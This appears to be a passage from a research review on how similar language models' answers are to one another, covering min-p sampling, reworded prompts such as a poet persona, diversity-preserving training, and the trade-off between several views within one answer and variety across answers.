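Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling by discarding every token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one and doubling the temperature to 2.0. Fewer pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.9 than under the usual settings, but 81 percent were still above 0.7 and 61.2 percent above 0.8.

It is unclear how much the change helped. Under the usual settings, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79 percent of model-prompt combinations. If the two percentages count the same thing, the new settings noticeably reduced similarity. But Jiang and colleagues describe the figure for the new settings as a share of pairs, and two settings changed at once, so any difference can't be attributed to min-p alone.

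Schaeffer and colleagues object that the test is weak evidence about sampling in general, because nobody had shown that min-p makes answers more diverse. They rely on an earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, of human ratings that min-p's inventors had collected. It found that the inventors had left out a third of the scores from their first study, and that neither of their two studies showed an advantage in quality or diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues add that one sampler's failure is not evidence about other samplers or about prompts.

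The formula for typical text suggests why sampling can only partly restore variety. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the power of 3 is equivalent to applying a temperature of one third to them, so a temperature of 3 would exactly undo it. But real samplers apply temperature to one token at a time, and high settings tend to make the text incoherent before they bring back rare ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also complain that the hivemind study offered no evidence that changes to training would work better, but other researchers have provided some. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* says that the penalty for moving away from the base model gives too much weight to majority opinions. Splitting the penalty into two separately adjustable parts produced models that could represent a wider range of viewpoints. Dierking and colleagues' method lets the developer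 set how often each view should appear, then trains the model to stay close to that target. In their experiments, this moved the model's stances closer to the target on one dimension while improving its score on another. Neither method's published tests concern questions about the good life.

### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a different prompt could do what min-p had not. With the same 15 models and twelve topics as before, they compared the plain request for a metaphor with five alternatives:

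- ask for a "creative" metaphor
- ask for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- ask for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- tell the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- tell the model to consider what most language models would write, then take a different approach

All five made the answers more varied on most embedding measures, and the poet persona usually had the largest effect. Answers written with that persona were about a quarter shorter than those to the plain request, so length doesn't explain the added variety. The table shows the results for all 15 models together, averaged over the topics. Claude Fable 5 again assigned the idea labels.

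| Measure | Plain request | Poet persona |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |
| Most common idea's share of classified answers | 48% | 34% |

Effective rank, which counts the directions in which answers vary, nearly tripled. The effective number of ideas rose by about a fifth, but this rise was not statistically significant. The prompt to avoid what other models would write had almost the same result, with an effective number of ideas of 3.97.

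The rewordings may have added some new ideas. The share of answers that fitted no common idea rose from 20 percent to around 40 percent or more. Some of those answers could contain rare new ideas, which the effective number leaves out, but they could equally be odd variations on old ideas, and the labels can't distinguish the two. The most common idea's share fell, so the answers probably became somewhat less uniform in content as well as wording.

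The models' average answers were slightly closer together under four of the five rewordings, as measured by Rao's quadratic entropy. A user who adopts the poet persona can expect more variety from each model, but not necessarily a bigger difference between different companies' models.

The same thing could happen with good-life questions. A model in the role of a poet might say that the meaning of life is to draw your own map, light your own lantern or compose your own song. The embeddings of these invented answers would differ because the images do, but the advice in all three is to choose your own path. A researcher would have to label stance separately to see whether a new prompt had changed it.

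Asking for originality could also steer a model away from what many people sincerely believe about the good life, a problem that matters less for metaphors. Family, for example, was the most common source of meaning in most of the countries that Pew surveyed, and a model told to avoid clichés might leave it out. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure whether the reworded prompts made the metaphors better or worse.

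None of these experiments has separate results for questions about meaning, success or wellbeing. The closest are Karouzos and colleagues' tests on contested topics, in which a model judged quality, and Dierking and colleagues' dilemmas about cultural values. It is therefore unknown whether a prompt or training method can make answers about the good life more varied without making them worse.

### Many views in one answer or across answers

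A model can offer variety by giving different views in different answers, or by including several views in each answer, the approach known as Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a labelling scheme that separates the two. A language model reads each answer to a yes-or-no question and labels its stance "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Under this scheme, a hundred "both" answers count as uniform even though each gives the reader two views, whereas a mix of fifty "yes" and fifty "no" answers counts as varied.

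The two kinds of variety can conflict for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose people hold $K$ views of success and every answer names $k$ of them, so its coverage is $k/K$. Let $p_i$ be the share of answers that name view $i$, so that the $p_i$ add up to $k$. For two independently drawn answers, the average share of the first answer's views that also appear in the second is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i^2\;\ge\;\frac{k}{K}$$

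The average overlap between answers can't be lower than the coverage of each one. If people hold eight views and every answer names four, at least half of an answer's views will reappear in the next on average. If every answer names all eight, the overlap is complete. A model that always names the same four also has complete overlap but only half the coverage, so it could increase coverage and reduce overlap until the two were equal.

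Menu answers may therefore be highly similar because each includes more views. Post-training might turn a base model's varied single-view answers into complete lists of views, which would raise average similarity even if no view disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show which perspectives a model has lost.

Whether variety within an answer or across answers is better depends on who is affected. Someone who asks once sees only one answer, so they learn about other views only if that answer includes them. Variety across answers might keep a society from hearing the same advice, but whether a particular person hears about duty or self-fulfilment would then depend on chance. Letting users request a perspective avoids that problem, as long as the model can still follow the request and the user knows what to ask for.

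Researchers who measure coverage also need a list of views to compare the answers with. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes the benchmark PluralEval, which extracts opinions from discussions among people, groups similar ones and has a model judge which groups an answer expresses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that such a list depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible, and suggests the list could vary by group. For example, a list of views on happiness from Tamil Nadu would probably give religion a larger place than one from the New Delhi area.

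Even with full coverage, a researcher would still have to code stance separately, because an answer can describe every view fairly and then end with "only you can decide which matters".
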